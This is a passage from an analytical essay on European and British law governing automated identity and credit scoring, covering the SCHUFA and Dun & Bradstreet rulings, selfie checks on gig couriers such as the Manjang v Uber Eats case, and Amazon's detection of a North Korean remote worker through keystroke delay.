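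The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that it is if a client "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

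The court considered each of the three conditions. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble includes "a measure" affecting someone, and the court found this broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low.

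The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the scoring to OQ, because it had made no decision. The bank might have to explain it, but generally wouldn't have the information.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, notes that a score is less clearly a decision than a loan refusal is, and that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Awkwardly, the same score can therefore be a decision when one client uses it but not when another does, and a vendor may not know which kind of client it has. But the alternative seems worse, because it would let two companies escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

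The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorized SCHUFA's scoring, so the ruling did not declare the company's business illegal. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that German law authorized the scoring, because the relevant provision regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation a person can demand

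A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her, among other things, that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her also showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

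An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself adequately, but CK had to go to court again to enforce the ruling. The Vienna court handling that case appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's so that she could check the answer.

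In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't understand either. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data.

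This suggestion works well for a score based on a few signals. In the earlier example of a customer who pays a deposit from a new phone in Lisbon, the bank could tell her that the estimated probability of fraud would have been 0.3% instead of 3.1% if she had used her old phone. She could then show the bank a police report that her old phone was stolen.

It works less well for typing recognition, where a neural network compares lists of hundreds of numbers. Telling someone that their typing was 0.92 away from the baseline doesn't explain why they were rejected. A vendor could instead say that the user held down keys for 130 milliseconds on average and usually holds them for 85. That would help someone with an injured hand, provided the difference in hold times caused the rejection. The court requires an account of what the system did, so a plausible explanation made up afterwards would not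 comply.

The court held that a company can't decide for itself whether trade secrets justify withholding an explanation. A company that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

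A further objection to explaining identity scores is that attackers could learn which signals to fake. The ruling covers trade secrets and other people's data, not security as such, but an operator could still argue that revealing its thresholds would endanger other users' accounts and ask for the same confidential procedure. The operator also has to be sure who is asking, because an explanation sent to an impostor would reveal the victim's habits. A genuine user who has failed the identity check may therefore need to prove their identity in another way before learning why they failed.

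These rights are also slow to enforce. More than five years after CK's first court victory, judges were still working out what the agency had to tell her. Someone who can't access their wages needs a person at the bank who can unlock the account the same day.

### Applying the rulings to an identity score

A vendor might analyze how people type, where they log in and which devices they use, then sell a risk score to a bank and an employer. The score looks like a decision in the court's broad sense because, like SCHUFA's, it is a calculated probability about a person. Article 22 could apply even if the vendor, unlike SCHUFA, only checks a present fact and doesn't predict anyone's behavior. The article covers automated processing in general and mentions profiling only as an example, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes analyzing someone's behavior, location or movements as well as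 predicting them.

The score is solely automated if software produces it without human involvement, even if one of the client's employees makes the final decision. In SCHUFA, the court looked at how the score was produced. The employee's role matters mainly for whether the client draws strongly on the score.

The court relied on what lenders did in practice, so a client's contract with the vendor that calls the score advisory may not be decisive. The base rate helps show whether reviewers are really making the decisions, because it affects what share of flags they should uphold. In the worked example with a million sessions, only 90 of 10,089 flags were right, so a careful reviewer should clear about 99% of them. If the reviewers there uphold nearly every flag, they are probably just approving what the software suggests. At a company under heavy attack, where half the flags are right, it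 would be reasonable to uphold a higher share. Dutch and Italian decisions on platform workers have also examined whether human involvement was real.

The court did not say how strong a score's influence on a decision has to be. A score that leads to refusal in almost all cases is enough, but one that an investigator considers along with a phone call and payment records probably is not. This leaves a wide range of cases unsettled, such as a bank that closes 60% of flagged accounts.

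Most flags fall outside Article 22 because their effect on the person is not significant enough. The GDPR's preamble lists two examples of decisions that qualify, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The refusal of CK's phone contract suggests that decisions about fairly modest services can also qualify, although the Court of Justice only assumed that Article 22 applied to her. A request for a code that takes a minute to answer is far less serious than any of these.

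| What happens after a high risk score | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| The user enters a code within a minute | Not covered, because the effect is small |
| The user can't receive the code, and software keeps a work account locked for the whole shift | Probably covered if the worker loses a day's pay |
| Software closes the user's bank account | Covered |
| An employee closes the account, as happens after nearly every high score | The score itself is probably an automated decision |
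| An investigator talks to the user, weighs other evidence and then closes the account | Probably not covered |

An operator can legally make decisions covered by Article 22 if one of the exceptions applies and it provides the required safeguards. In the third row, it doesn't matter whether the bank bought the score or calculated it, because the bank's own software decides to close the account. The SCHUFA ruling matters most in the fourth row, where a human uses the score to decide what happens to the customer.

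The second row shows why the same step-up check can have different legal consequences for different people. Suppose the software sends a code to 1,000 flagged users and locks out the 50 who don't enter it correctly. A flag then leads to a lockout 5% of the time on average, but every time for someone without a working phone. The vendor could reasonably argue that its client doesn't draw strongly on the score when it locks accounts, since most flagged users get through. The client would still have to answer for the lockout, because its software imposed it automatically.

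Small interruptions can also add up. In the earlier example, the typist whose words the system rejects 40% of the time gets about eight flags a day. If each takes a minute to clear, the typist loses about 29 hours over 220 working days, while a typical colleague with 0.1 flags a day loses about 22 minutes. A court might regard the total as a significant effect on someone's working life, but neither ruling considers whether to add up small effects.

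### The argument from fraud prevention

Operators have a good argument that the law allows identity scoring even when the effects are serious. Under the preamble, laws may authorize automated decisions to monitor and prevent fraud and to ensure "the security and reliability of a service". Catching impostors serves both purposes, and customers benefit when software can stop a thief at any hour without waiting for an employee.

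However, this passage only describes what a law may authorize, so the operator still has to cite a specific law with suitable safeguards. Banks will have a strong legal basis once the Payment Services Regulation obliges them to monitor payments and suspend suspicious ones, but a duty to suspend a payment is a weaker basis for automatically closing a customer's account. A private employer that scores its staff may have no such law to cite.

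If no specific law authorizes automated scoring, an operator can argue that the scoring is necessary for its contract with the user. This argument is persuasive for the score and for a short suspension, because checking a million sessions by hand is impossible. It is less persuasive for a permanent closure, because a human can review the case while the account is suspended. The operator would also have to explain why less intrusive protection, such as passkeys, isn't enough.

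Consent is a poor basis for behavioral identity scoring, because an employee who fears losing a job can hardly refuse freely, and if users could decline the scoring, an impostor could decline it too.

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, the person keeps the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. So a dispute over Article 22 is less likely to end a security program than to determine whether someone wrongly locked out can reach a person who can let them back in.

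The safeguards against errors and discrimination may be more demanding. The preamble mentions discriminatory effects based on health, ethnic origin and other grounds. Neither ruling requires a particular test, but an operator that has never compared error rates between groups would struggle to show that it had taken appropriate measures.

### When typing counts as biometric data

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, which it calls special categories. These include data about health, religion and ethnic origin, and "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Article 9 prohibits using such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

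Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Keystroke times that a word processor records only to fix a slow keyboard shouldn't qualify, because nobody has processed them to identify the typist, but an embedding that a security system uses to confirm who is typing probably qualifies.

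The definition also covers data that merely confirm an identity, which is what the system is for. This weakens the argument a vendor could make that typing isn't distinctive enough to identify anyone uniquely. The best system in the Keystroke Verification Challenge did have an equal error rate of over 3%, so many strangers would pass as any given user in a large population. But accepting the argument would mean lighter rules for less accurate systems, which wrongly reject more people.

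The IP address, country and browser in a typical login score are personal data, even though they don't describe a person's body or how they act. An operator that uses typing data to look for signs of Parkinson's disease is processing health data, even if it collected the data for another purpose.

Under Article 22, a contract alone cannot justify an automated decision based on special-category data. The operator needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. An employer that adds typing rhythm to a score based on devices and locations may therefore make the score more accurate but lose the contract exception, its most practical legal justification for locking people out automatically.

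### Identity checks under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the type of credit score in SCHUFA can be high-risk while a bank's impostor detection is not. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but it excludes AI systems for detecting financial fraud from that entry. Its entry on biometrics also excludes verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

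This makes some sense, because a quick fingerprint check is less intrusive than an assessment of someone's finances. But the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on its error rate or what happens to the people it rejects. It could cover a behavioral system that locks out many genuine users as easily as an accurate one.

The words "sole purpose" offer some protection against function creep. An employer that also uses a typing system to monitor how staff behave or perform is going beyond verification, and the act separately lists such monitoring as high-risk. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that amendments postponing some of the act's deadlines took effect in July. The exclusions don't affect the GDPR, so a bank whose fraud detection isn't high-risk must still comply with Article 22.

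### Proposed EU changes and the new British law

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped this change.

The Council of the EU's later draft of May 21, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. However, its explanatory part still appears to let a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. This would settle a dispute over the word "necessary", because on a strict reading, a bank that could hire more reviewers can't rely on the contract exception. Reviewing the 10,089 flags in the worked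 example at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, so the bank has a case for automation. But if its software closed all the flagged accounts without review, it would lock out the innocent owners of up to 9,999 accounts.

The Commission also proposed a new exception for biometric verification. According to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality*, its main condition is that the biometric data must be under the person's sole control. In the May draft, this means users can decide when and how a company uses their data, and the company has no technical means of reading the data unencrypted. Companies should also prefer methods without biometrics where possible.

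A fingerprint that never leaves the user's phone could easily meet this condition. A typing profile stored on a vendor's server would not meet it if the vendor could read the profile, and neither would a system that scores people all day without letting them choose when. A phone that checked its owner's typing locally and sent the bank only the result would come closer, but the owner would still need to be able to switch the check off. The exception would therefore favor occasional checks on the user's own device over continuous scoring.

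None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, and its wording may differ from the May draft. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) gives the text's length as 179 pages. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate a common text.

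Britain has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions based on ordinary personal data. Organizations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for special-category data, so whether typing rhythm counts as biometric data may matter even more in Britain than in the EU. The answer can determine whether a company needs a special justification to lock someone out automatically or only has to offer a way to appeal. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but don't have to follow them, since both came after Britain left the EU's legal system.

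## Repeated identity checks on couriers and drivers

Couriers and drivers for app companies get their work through an account. If the company locks the account by mistake, the worker can lose a day's pay, or the job if the lock is permanent. Flags that lock workers out are therefore among the most likely to have effects significant enough to meet that requirement of Article 22 of the GDPR.

Platforms check workers repeatedly because a login doesn't show who is doing the work. Someone who has passed the background and right-to-work checks can rent the account to someone who hasn't, and a passenger may then ride with an unvetted driver. Passwords and passkeys don't prevent this, because the account holder can share the password or hand over the phone. None of the cases below involved AI impostors, although someone could use a generated face to attack the same selfie checks.

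In Britain, someone other than the account holder can sometimes make deliveries without breaking the rules. Uber Eats, for example, lets couriers send a substitute if they register that person's details. When a selfie doesn't match the account holder, the company therefore has to work out whether it shows a registered substitute, someone renting the account, or the courier in a bad photo.

### How Uber Eats combined selfies, devices and locations

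Companies rarely disclose how they combine these signals, but Uber had to explain part of its system when a courier took it to an employment tribunal. Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) records Uber's description of the selfie check it rolled out in August 2020. The app prompts the courier to take a selfie, and the courier chooses whether software or people compare it with the profile photo. With human review, a selfie fails if at least two of three specialists decide that it doesn't match or is a photo of a photo. Three reviewers also look at any selfie the software rejects.

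After a first failure, Uber asked the courier whether they were using a substitute. Uber deactivated the courier after any later failure, but the courier could appeal.

Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) adds the rules that used devices and locations, which had internal nicknames:

- "Mutombo" checks asked couriers for a selfie at various intervals.
- "Bounce" checks asked for one when a change of device, together with the place and time of a login, suggested that more than one person was using the account.
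- The "McFly" rule deactivated an account after four Bounce events if the courier had ever failed an identity check.

Requiring two kinds of evidence is sensible in principle, since a new phone or a bad selfie proves little alone. But an old failure becomes weaker evidence as checks accumulate. If the false rejection rate were 0.5% and a courier took 200 selfies a year, 63% of honest couriers would fail at least once that year. For those couriers, the McFly rule would from then on in effect depend only on devices and locations. Uber could have avoided this by letting old failures expire, or by having someone recheck the old photo before closing the account.

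The four Bounce events may also share one cause. A courier who switches between a new phone and an old one with a failing battery might trigger several in two days.

### The removal of Pa Edrissa Manjang

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man of African descent, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to Uber, he completed 43 selfie checks between September 10, 2020 and April 27, 2021, or about one every five days. He chose software review for 36 of them and passed every time. He chose human review for the other seven and failed once, on December 1.

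Four days after that failure, Uber asked him to register a substitute. He didn't, so Uber recorded a first verification failure. This step worked badly for anyone the reviewers had wrongly rejected, because a courier who had taken the selfie himself had no substitute to register. If he had sent someone else, he could register that person, and Uber would treat the next failure as a first one again.

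Between April 27 and 29, 2021, the app prompted Manjang for five more selfies. Uber's system also recorded four Bounce events on April 28 and 29. These events and the December failure together triggered the McFly rule.

On the evening of April 30, Manjang received an email saying that Uber had permanently suspended him for repeatedly sharing his account. A message later that night attributed the suspension to a failed facial recognition check. He replied that he had not shared the account and that the algorithm appeared to be racist. The next morning, support staff cited "continued mismatches" in his photos, and he asked for a human to review them. An agent then told him that Uber had reviewed the account and would not restore it.

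Uber later accepted that much of this was wrong. Its records showed no failed selfie in April. The support staff could not see the facial verification records and never passed the complaint to the team that could. Uber could not establish what review, if any, took place before Ken's reply.

Uber restored Manjang's account on September 16, four and a half months after the removal, but didn't tell him. It had tried to review the December failure, but the selfie was no longer available for privacy reasons, so it decided it could not confirm the failure. Staff later recovered the photo and concluded that, although it was dark, it probably showed Manjang. By Uber's account, therefore, human reviewers had probably falsely rejected the photo, and that identity failure led to his removal.

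Deleting selfies protects couriers' privacy, but a company that deletes the photo and keeps the failed check on record can't correct a mistaken result. Deleting both at the same time would be fairer.

A majority vote among three reviewers doesn't help much with a dark photo. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of clear photos. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will reject a clear photo only 0.7% of the time. But if a photo is so dark that each has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the majority will do so 65% of the time. For photos this hard, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single reviewer, and asking for another selfie in better light would be more useful.

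### The claim and the settlement

Manjang brought his claim on October 1, 2021, funded by the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union. He alleged harassment, victimization (punishing someone for complaining of discrimination) and indirect race discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

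Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim without a trial. It argued mainly that the facial recognition software Manjang blamed had never rejected him. That is a serious objection if the company's records are complete.

Manjang's lawyers replied that the records left out some of his selfies. Uber's witness said that when a selfie is unclear, the system does not compare it and the courier is not penalized. But the courier still has to spend time retaking the photo. If the software that judges clarity works less well on dark skin, Black couriers would have to retake more photos, and these retakes would not appear in the number of failed checks. The tribunal never heard evidence that could settle whether this happened.

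Manjang's lawyers also cited research suggesting that human reviewers can be racially biased, and added an alternative claim that human checks discriminated against him. In a statement published by the ADCU, the drivers' union, James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange alleged that Uber had singled Manjang out for extra checks because of his ethnicity. Uber called the allegation of extra checks speculation because Manjang had not named a white courier it checked less often.

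Employment Judge Frazer refused to strike out the claim in July 2022. Uber's reasons had changed, and Frazer held that its selfie records were only "one piece of the puzzle". Uber appealed and then asked the tribunal to reconsider. In October 2023, Frazer removed one allegation about the company's conduct during the litigation but again let the case continue. Frazer described the decision to deactivate the account as automated and left it to a trial to establish how much facial recognition had contributed to it.

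Uber had argued that the McFly rule wasn't fully automated because a human had checked the earlier selfie, or could have if the courier had asked. But a person who checked a photo in December did not decide whether to close the account in April. By Uber's reasoning, almost any automated decision would count as human if someone had once handled part of the data.

The tribunal had scheduled a 17-day hearing for November 2024, but the two sides settled in March 2024. *UK HR Two-Minute Monthly* (2024), from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that no tribunal therefore ruled on whether the software discriminates. Some press coverage went further than the evidence. For example, Moss (2024) stated as fact in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* that ethnically biased technology had led to the suspension.

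In BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, Uber said its checks include "robust human review", but the company's account to the tribunal doesn't support that description in Manjang's case. Human reviewers probably made the mistake in December, and the staff who answered him in May could not see the relevant records. EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* criticizes Uber for not telling him his account was being deactivated and for giving him no effective way to challenge the decision. Those criticisms are well supported regardless of the software's error rate.

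### How often selfie checks reject genuine people

One courier's history isn't enough to tell whether a system rejects some groups more often than others. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government login service Login.gov, sponsored a much larger test. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for five commercial products and 3,991 people. For each product, participants used their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, mostly outside a laboratory. The researchers replaced the products' names with animal names.

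| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None |

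The researchers set the margins by resampling the participants 1,000 times and measuring how far group error rates varied by chance. They called a product inequitable if the error rate for any age, gender, ethnic or skin-tone group fell outside its margin. Hedgehog was equitable by this test, but it rejected about half of all genuine users.

Staying within the margin is weak evidence of equal treatment. Marmot could have rejected 7% of one group and 14% of another and still passed the test. The darkest skin-tone group had only 576 participants, and three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for that group. A larger sample might have revealed more differences or shown that these results were due to chance.

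The US government's rules are stricter on this point. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, NIST's current guidelines require that no demographic group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. They also require face matching for most government identity checks to reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. Marmot's average rate was 10.5%, so if the 25% limit applied to the whole process, a group's rate could reach 13.1%, while the study's margin allows 15%. Dingo would break the limit because its rate for Black participants was above 21.3%, at least a third worse than its average.

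The 5% requirement isn't directly comparable with the table because it covers only the matching of two faces. A product in the study could also reject someone because the card was blurred or because it couldn't confirm that the selfie showed a live person, and the published results don't separate these causes. The results also exclude people who gave up partway, who may have had more trouble with the technology. They don't show how many impostors each product would accept, so a lenient product could look good in this table.

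In September 2024, Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* described GSA's results as preliminary. The agency expected to publish a final report in 2025 with error rates for every step. Researchers also planned to examine whether people with cheaper phones were rejected more often, according to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*. That question matters for couriers, but GSA does not appear to have published the final report.

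Results for behavioral scoring are missing too. The study's privacy assessment lists the data company LexisNexis as a supplier. GSA's *LexisNexis Risk Solutions (LNRS) Identity Proofing Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2022), written for Login.gov, describes the company's ThreatMetrix Behavioral Biometrics, which analyzes keystrokes (without recording which letters or numbers people type), mouse movements, touchscreen actions and phone sensors for signs of fraud, remote control and bots. According to the Login.gov assessment, these signals are highly correlated with bot activity, but it gives no error rates. The published study covers only the five selfie products, so it doesn't show whether the behavioral product rejects some groups more often.

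### A single test and a working year

The study's rejection rates can't be applied directly to each of a courier's selfies. Participants also had to photograph an identity card, and a daily check that skips this step has fewer ways to fail. But a courier may have to take the selfie outside a restaurant on a wet night, without the good light a participant can look for at home.

As with typing checks, a small gap between groups can grow over repeated tests. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1% of selfies from one group and 2% from another, and that errors are independent. Over 43 checks, the number Manjang took, 35% of the first group and 58% of the second would fail at least once. A rule that removes couriers after two failures would remove 7% of the first group and 21% of the second, so a twofold difference in error rates would become a threefold difference in removals.

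A one-time check usually has a fallback. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people's access to US government services, describes a 2025 Social Security Administration plan to require people who couldn't verify their identity online to go to a field office. The trip is a heavy burden for many disabled people, but staff there can look at the person and their document. A courier whose app rejects a selfie at 7 p.m. may have no office to visit, and the evening's work will be over before anyone answers an email.

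Platforms could keep the checks and reduce the harm by allowing several attempts, letting the courier finish the current delivery, and offering a live video call before suspending anyone. The call would also stop some account renters, although a good real-time face swap might get past it.

### What the Amsterdam court expected of human reviewers

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Both companies ran their European operations from the Netherlands, which gave the Dutch courts jurisdiction.

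Uber had removed several drivers for alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the human involvement Uber had shown in some of the removals was hardly more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. The court ordered Uber to explain how it had made these decisions.

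This is a useful test for identity checks because it depends on what the reviewer was able to do. Manjang's support agents would have failed it because they had neither his photos nor the records of his checks. A reviewer who can see the selfie, knows why the system flagged the account and speaks to the courier before closing it would be much more likely to pass.

Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver, which estimated the risk of fraud in general rather than whether the right person was driving. Ola argued that it needed to protect its trade secrets, but the court ordered it to disclose information about how it used the score. From that information, a driver with an unexpectedly high score might find that the system had mistaken an ordinary habit, such as canceling rides in a dangerous area, for cheating.

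In October 2023, a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros because it still hadn't properly explained why it had removed two drivers, even though they had already won the right to an explanation in court.

### Face recognition and location tracking at Foodinho

Italy's data-protection authority has examined the surveillance of delivery riders. In November 2024, it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, 5 million euros for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. The investigation followed a rider's death in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After he died, the company sent an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms.

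Foodinho used face recognition to verify that the right rider was working. The authority found that the company had no valid legal basis for processing this biometric data and prohibited it from continuing. The decision doesn't prevent a platform from checking who is working, for example by having an employee compare two photos by eye. That isn't biometric data processing under the GDPR, whose definition requires specific technical processing. But manual comparison may only replace one source of error with another, as Manjang's rejection by human reviewers shows.

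The authority also found that the app had collected riders' locations while running in the background and, until August 2023, even when closed. The app had also passed location data to other companies. The authority ordered Foodinho to turn off background location tracking and to display an icon when tracking is on. A platform needs to know where a rider is during a delivery but has much less reason to know where the rider sleeps, although that information could help it find rented accounts.

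### Asylum hotels as a warning sign

In July 2025, the British government announced that it would share the locations of hotels housing asylum seekers with Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats. The companies were to look for accounts with heavy use near the hotels, which might mean that the account holders had rented them out. Asylum seekers generally can't work during their first year of waiting, and after that they need permission and can do only certain jobs. The companies had agreed a few weeks earlier to increase their face checks.

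The plan had a reasonable purpose. People who rent accounts have no insurance or employment rights, and the account holder can keep much of what they earn. But being at or near a hotel doesn't show that a courier is working illegally, because many people there have every right to work. Hotels are often in town centers, close to the restaurants where couriers wait for orders, and some couriers live next door. Someone who has just received refugee status can work legally but may stay in the hotel for several weeks until they find a home.

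Suppose a city has 10,000 courier accounts, and 100 of them are rented to people in asylum hotels. The companies flag any account whose user spends a lot of time near one of these hotels, which picks out 90 of the rented accounts and 297 (3%) of the other 9,900.

| | Rented accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time near a hotel during shifts | 90 | 297 | 23% |
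| Phone near a hotel overnight | 90 | 50 | 64% |

In the second row, only 0.5% of the other couriers are assumed to sleep near a hotel. Overnight locations make the flag far more accurate, but the companies would have to track couriers while they aren't working, which is what the Italian authority objected to at Foodinho. The couriers still wrongly flagged would mostly be neighbors and recent refugees, who would have to move to stop triggering the flag.

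If the companies suspend every account flagged during shifts, 297 lawful couriers lose their income. If they ask for a selfie instead and the check wrongly rejects 2%, about six do. The extra check is clearly better, although someone renting an account may also pass it if the account holder is nearby. Asking the same lawful couriers for selfies every evening because of where they live would still be unfair, so a courier who passes should be exempt from that flag for some time.

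It is unclear how much the companies have relied on the hotel locations since. The government has publicized arrests of delivery riders, but it made them in street operations, so they are little evidence of how many location flags were right. In December 2025, Parliament passed the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act, which extends the duty to check workers' right to work to gig companies. A check when someone joins can't detect whether they later rent out the account, so the new duty gives platforms a further reason to keep checking who is using it.

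## Keystroke delay and the search for false remote employees at Amazon

A courier who rents someone else's account still has to turn up at a restaurant in the right city, but a remote programmer may never meet anyone from the company. The person doing the work can therefore be in a different country from the person the company thinks it hired.

In December 2025, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, told Bloomberg how the company had caught a false remote employee. A staffing agency had filled a technical job at Amazon with someone who supposedly lived in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. The worker's keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of the usual few dozen, according to heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. PC Gamer's *Keystroke lag alerts Amazon security staff* reports that investigators found someone was controlling the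 laptop remotely and traced the connection as far as China. The worker's application then exposed the fraud because it resembled those of earlier North Korean applicants. Amazon removed the worker after a few days of monitoring, and Schmidt said the worker had not had access to important data.

Schmidt added that Amazon would not have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans. The delay was therefore a reason to investigate, and it may not have been the first sign. In heise's account, the delay set off the alarm, but in PC Gamer's, a separate alert about unusual behavior on the laptop came first.

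### What a delay of 110 milliseconds shows

The signal was network delay, not typing rhythm, so it would have been the same if the American named on the application had used the same connection. The delay is closer to the round-trip time that the Telenor researchers tested as a substitute for the IP address.

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. Phoenix is about 1,800 km from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle, so a keystroke takes at least 9 milliseconds to get there. The route from Beijing to Seattle through a laptop in Phoenix is about 12,300 km, so a keystroke takes at least 61 milliseconds. Actual delays are longer because cables don't run straight, and routers and remote-control software add time.

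Distance sets a minimum delay but no maximum. A one-way delay of 20 milliseconds proves that a signal came from within 4,000 km, but a delay of 110 milliseconds proves only that it came from within 22,000 km, a range that covers the whole Earth. A short delay is therefore good evidence that someone is nearby, while a long one is weak evidence that they are far away.

The press reports also don't explain why Amazon saw the extra delay. Software on the laptop would normally register a remote keystroke when it arrived in Arizona, and the rest of the trip to Seattle should have taken the usual few dozen milliseconds. Amazon must have measured something that included the remote link, or else the laptop's own traffic was taking a detour. Who gets flagged by mistake would depend on which of these happened.

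Many honest employees have long delays too:

| Cause | Why the delay is long | What a second check can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite internet | Going up to a high-orbit satellite and back takes about 240 milliseconds | The IP address usually identifies a satellite provider, which explains the delay but doesn't prove where the worker is |
| Company VPN | From Phoenix to Seattle through Frankfurt is about 17,000 km, or at least 86 milliseconds | The company's own records show the route |
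| Private VPN | The same detour | The worker can switch it off for a test |
| Slow home connection | Data wait in a queue | Repeated measurements help, since the shortest delay over several days is the most informative |
| Approved travel | The worker really is far away | The travel record explains it |
| Remote desktop | The worker controls the laptop from another computer | Approval of the software isn't enough, because the company still has to find out who is at the other end |

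Unapproved travel is a harder case. If an employee spends a month abroad with a sick parent without telling anyone, the delay correctly indicates her location, but she is not an impostor. She may have broken a company or tax rule. An employer that disciplines her for it is using its impostor detection to enforce attendance, which is function creep.

The method would also miss an AI agent posing as an employee on the laptop in Arizona. The agent would produce its keystrokes there, so they would reach Seattle as fast as an honest employee's.

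### The case for looking

The schemes brought North Korea nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. The worker typically applies under a stolen or borrowed American identity, and an accomplice in the United States keeps the employer's laptop connected at home. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm.

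Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona with 90 laptops. Fortune (2025) reported that it helped workers get 309 jobs that paid a total of $17.1 million, and that nearly 70 Americans had their identities stolen. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Heise identifies her as the host in the Amazon case, but PC Gamer treats her case as separate, so the connection is uncertain.

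More prosecutions followed. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities at more than 100 companies. In September 2026, federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas. The following month, the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of about 187 devices and charges against 14 people. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that prosecutors say two Americans among them helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies.

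The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says that besides collecting wages, North Korean IT workers almost always take data out of the company, since most have to record their screens for their own supervisors. Some extort employers who remove them. Alger's *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (2026) reports that even a US federal agency has hired one.

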